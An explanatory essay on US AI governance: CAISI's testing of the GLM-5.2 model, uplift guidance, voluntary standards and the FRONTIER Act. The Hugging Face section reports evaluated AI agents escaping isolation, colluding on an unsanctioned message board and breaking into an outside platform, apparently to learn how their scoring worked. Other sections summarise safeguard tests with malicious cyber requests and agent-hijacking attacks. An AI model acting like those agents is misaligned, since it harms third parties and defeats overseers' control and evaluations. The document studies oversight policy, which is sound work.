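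In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, treated the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. But the priorities narrowed. Lutnick told the Center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence in rival countries' systems, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Those three companies signed their agreements in May 2026, and most of the leading American developers then had one.

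On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and agencies began to write "super intelligence" instead. In ordinary technical use, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. Federal documents now use the phrase for all AI, which would include the bank's chatbot. NIST now calls the Center the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's new drafts use "SI" and belong to a new series, SP 2400. One of them, released on 9 November (NIST, 2026), classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them.

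The Center's official tasks can now conflict. NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government and as the leader of unclassified tests of industry's models. It is also supposed to help industry write voluntary standards and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A tester that depends on companies' goodwill for access has some reason to avoid upsetting them. It is therefore important that the Center publish its methods, though this incentive doesn't make its results wrong.

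### How the Center tested GLM-5.2

The Center publishes its methods. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the Center downloaded the model, ran it on its own cloud servers and compared it with leading American models. The Center first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up.

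These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| PortBench: rewriting software tools in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to public code | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
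| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

All four models answer nearly all of the science questions correctly, so those questions barely separate them. PortBench, the Center's own software test, separates them much better. The Center keeps it private, so developers can't train on the answers. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. This is a good argument for having a government tester with its own tests.

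To combine the results, the Center used item response theory, a method from exam marking. It gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and treats the chance of success as

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. On the scale used in the Center's charts, an extra 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would solve that task about 91% of the time. The Center fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

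A single capability score hides a model's uneven strengths. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview 70.5% to 65.6% on another set of hacking challenges but lost badly on ExploitBench. The Center partly addressed this by fitting a separate scale for cyber skills, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

The tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused on ten tasks that asked for a working exploit without stating any malicious intent. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it while it worked as an agent with email, calendars and documents. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. The Center scored whether it complied and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. Anyone running their own copy can remove the safeguards.

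The Center finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the model's release (CAISI, 2026). By then nobody could withdraw the copies people had downloaded. The findings could inform buyers and officials, but the Center did not set a threshold for an acceptable model or judge whether this one was safe.

Its other published evaluations of Chinese models also focus on capability. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found the model about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), when the model's weights had not yet been released.

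### Guidance on measurement

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than without it. For many dangers, uplift is a more useful measure than a benchmark score, which describes what the model can do alone. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the Center asked on 24 November 2026 for comments on SP 2400-801, draft guidance for measuring uplift. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

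The basic experiment resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use the AI system and the rest to use only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. If 35 of 100 people complete a laboratory task with the system and 20 of 100 complete it without, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Even with 200 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 points, which includes both minor and serious effects. Such studies are also expensive, and slow enough that developers may release a newer model before the results are ready. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they must use harmless substitutes and argue about how well these represent the real task.

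The uplift draft adds to a growing body of advice on measurement, which the Task Force had asked for. An earlier draft from the Center, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge." ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models on data withheld from developers.

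Some of this work may become consensus standards. Under a pilot called Zero Drafts, NIST writes a first version, gathers comments and offers the text to private standards bodies, which usually start without a draft. The first release contains templates for describing AI models and datasets, according to CADE Project's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. Starting from NIST's text could save the committees a good deal of time. It also gives a government agency more influence over the initial draft than the Task Force's description of a bottom-up system suggests.

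Private firms are also building some of the tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, released a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the Center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the benchmark should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so the government needs to be able to check such tests itself.

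### The Center's money and legal powers

Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center in fiscal 2026. By comparison, Z.ai, which is small relative to the American developers, had revenue of about $105 million in 2025.

No statute establishes the Center, so an administration can reorganise or rename it, as this one has done twice. Obernolte returned to the problem in 2026 with a bill to establish the Center in law under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

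Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the Center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount, and also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on hiring technical experts. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported a higher figure but didn't want the dispute to endanger the bill. No vote by the full House had been reported by early December 2026. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

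The Center can test any open-weight model without permission, and can buy access to other models like any customer. It needs a developer's cooperation to see a model before release or to test it without its outer safeguards. In the GLM-5.2 comparison, it tested the American models' capabilities on non-public versions with those safeguards turned off. Its agreements with developers and the White House's August 2026 testing framework are both voluntary.

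The Center cannot make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault, publish a result or delay a release. It may have the most influence through federal purchasing. It has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support AI evaluations during procurement for USAi, a federal AI platform. Developers may have to take the Center's findings seriously if they want those sales, but can otherwise ignore them.

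## Are voluntary standards enough for AI?

The Center's lack of legal power would matter less if developers followed good voluntary standards. Advocates of the American system expect most developers to follow them, and expect that mandatory rules would often make things worse.

### The case for voluntary standards

Developers know the most about their models, usually see failures first, and employ many of the people who know how to test for them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a way to use private expertise. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, which would give companies a reason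 to join voluntarily.

Guidance can also change faster than law. Adam Thierer of R Street has long advocated "soft law", guidelines and standards that people can revise as a technology develops. NIST can rewrite a guide without a vote in Congress, while the generator rule is still unfinished after almost twenty years.

A rule written too early can also make a bad test compulsory. Suppose that in 2024 Congress had required a pass mark on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. By the summer of 2026 the leading models had almost the same scores on it, so companies would have been spending money on a test from which regulators could learn very little.

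Shared standards can also open foreign markets. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If American methods become the international standard, American companies face fewer conflicting demands abroad. In 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who also served on the Task Force, gave a different reason, arguing that "American-led technical standards" can help AI develop in a way that reflects democratic values, economic freedom and the rule of law (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

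### Objections and replies

Companies don't have to follow voluntary standards, but advocates argue that buyers, insurers and courts can punish those that don't. That worked for boilers, where an insurer could inspect the machine and knew roughly what an explosion would cost. Insurers have no comparable record of losses from AI disasters, and a victim may never have dealt with the developer.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that skips a month of safety testing can release its model a month earlier. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include a public acknowledgement and a check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A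 binding rule would remove the advantage of skimping on safety among the companies it covers, though it would do little about competitors it can't reach.

Large companies can also dominate the committees, although they lobby regulators as well. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half the members of Europe's main AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. ANSI's balance rule limits the votes of any one interest, but it doesn't give consumer groups the staff or the access to models they would need to challenge a developer's technical claims.

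Consensus is also slow. An ISO standard typically takes about three years, and developers release several generations of models in that time. The AI Risk Management Framework, as guidance, was faster to produce, but it lacks the legitimacy that consensus gives ISO/IEC 42001. Neither document has both advantages, though advocates sometimes credit voluntary standards with both.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification also covers how a company manages AI. It doesn't test whether any particular model is safe, so a buyer would be wrong to treat it as proof of safety. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Auditors check that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects failures. These checks have some value because a company without such procedures will probably miss problems, and auditors have few agreed tests of outcomes to use instead.

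### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The best evidence concerns eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test models before release and to protect the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

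*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

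These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also get zero. The results show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its commitments, not that eleven companies had poor security. For a system that depends on reputation, that is nearly as serious.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess and manage severe risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card with safety information weeks later. That August, TIME reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. No official had the authority to decide who was right, and Google faced no penalty.

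### The White House's voluntary tests

The Trump administration also took a voluntary approach to testing AI models' hacking abilities. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity that called for a framework to test whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House completed the framework on 3 August but did not publish it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that models should be tested before wide release, and that the government invites developers to take part but does not require them to.

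A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaking any rule. Taking part gives officials an early warning, which could be valuable if the model turns out to be dangerous. But while the framework is unpublished, outside researchers can't check the tests or say what result should delay a release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, before the framework was ready, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

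Existing guidance covered the general problem. The Manage function of the AI Risk Management Framework says an organisation should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and NIST's general security guidance recommends giving software only the access it needs. This guidance is voluntary, so OpenAI could have followed all or none of it. Neither the Framework nor its generative AI profile specifies how well a developer must isolate agents before testing their hacking skills. The White House's tests wouldn't have filled this gap, because they measure what a model can do, and this failure happened while a developer was running that kind of test.

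California already had a binding law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a risk framework and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. But a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, though OpenAI could have disputed whether that applied.

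Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which he introduced on 23 July, would make any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident. Under the Act, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the break-in to the Commerce Department, which could then have ordered a new assessment by an outside verifier. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, apparently had the break-in in mind when she said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the report would have been confidential, and Congress would have received only anonymised annual totals.

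A reporting rule would have done more to improve the response to the attack than to prevent it. The Act would also require the largest developers to let verifiers examine risks from internal use of their models. A good verifier might have noticed weak isolation, but the Act sets no technical requirement for isolation. California relied on broader law when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

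### Europe's missing standards

A legislature can also pass a binding rule before anyone has written the standards needed to apply it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, on matters like accuracy, data quality and human oversight. European standards bodies were to write the technical detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

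The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committees missed. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them until as late as December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until as late as August 2028. It gave the lack of standards as a main reason.

The delay supports the advocates' warning about legislating too early, but it also counts against relying on committees, since it arose in the consensus process the advocates recommend. For general-purpose models, the EU instead had independent experts write a code of practice, with comments from companies and campaigners. They finished in under a year, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Developers may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but the legal duties still apply to them. The code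 has less consensus behind it than a formal standard would, but it was ready before the duties took effect in August 2025.

### From the Task Force to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's first step towards binding rules was a draft of the Great American AI Act, which he and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The 269-page package also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. It kept much of the Task Force's agenda for standards. The Center would have developed voluntary standards, and the government would have formed coalitions with allies to promote standards led by the private sector, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. But the draft would also have required large developers to hire auditors licensed by the Center.

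Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the rules for developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It gave the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The draft would have put a three-year block on state laws aimed at the development of AI models, while the bill would block only state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but with no expiry date.

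The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, and each tier also carries the duties of those above it in this table:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
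| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

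### What the auditors would check

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor would report each year whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its own published framework. The developer could weaken that framework if it published a justification within 30 days, but not below minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary.

Licensed verifiers would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, a model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a developer expects $20 billion in benefits from a model that could cause $5 trillion in damage. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected damage is $5 billion and the model passes, but at one in a hundred it is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure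 such a probability well enough to tell these cases apart, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

Verifiers would also propose their own benchmarks and metrics, which the Under Secretary would have to find adequate before granting a licence. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, prefers this design to "baking detailed technical standards into law" because methods can change without a new law. But a developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it, and so could look for a lenient one. The bill tries to limit this with conflict-of-interest rules and would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of any verifier that approved inadequate safeguards.

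A critical assessment would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have to describe its response within 14 days, and the verifier would judge that response. The verification section doesn't itself require the developer to make the recommended changes, though the Under Secretary's regulations could.

The bill doesn't mention NIST or the Center. A developer would have to explain how its framework incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". These could include the AI Risk Management Framework, but the developer could choose which approaches to rely on. In the June draft, this provision referred to national and international standards (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). NIST's work could still matter if the Under Secretary drew on it when writing regulations. The 1996 law on technical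 standards would also favour voluntary consensus standards in those regulations, if committees produced suitable ones in time.

The Act's computing threshold bears out the advocates' fear of writing a poor method into law. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold above 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better techniques let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the Act.

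### Critics and prospects

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, DLA Piper reports. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

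Narrowing the proposal seems to have helped. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said comments on the draft had produced a better bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed outside reviews. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the sponsors aimed the override at frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which gives OpenAI an interest in a single federal rule. Illinois already requires outside audits, so for developers there the Act would replace one binding rule with another.

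The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reported in late November that the sponsors had released a revised outline, but counted the bill among several stalled proposals. The bill will die if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. Democrats then take control of both houses, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

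### Did Obernolte change his mind?

On one reading, Obernolte abandoned his 2024 position. The Task Force did not recommend requiring private developers to follow a standard, preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, and argued against universal licensing. His bill would create a new regulator for general-purpose models and allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model. Large developers could not legally operate a frontier model without registering, although the bill gives no grounds for refusing a complete registration.

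Obernolte's allies describe the legislation as the next step in the Task Force's "incremental approach". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the June draft "builds on the bipartisan House AI Task Force" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The bill covers only a few companies, so most AI would remain under the sector-by-sector approach.

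The second reading fits the record better on the question of who must comply, because the Task Force never ruled out mandatory standards. It fits less well on the question of who writes the rules. In 2024, Obernolte and his colleagues wanted open committees to set standards by consensus, with NIST's support. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would write its own framework and each verifier would propose its own tests, subject to a federal official's approval. The bill gives the consensus committees no specific role.
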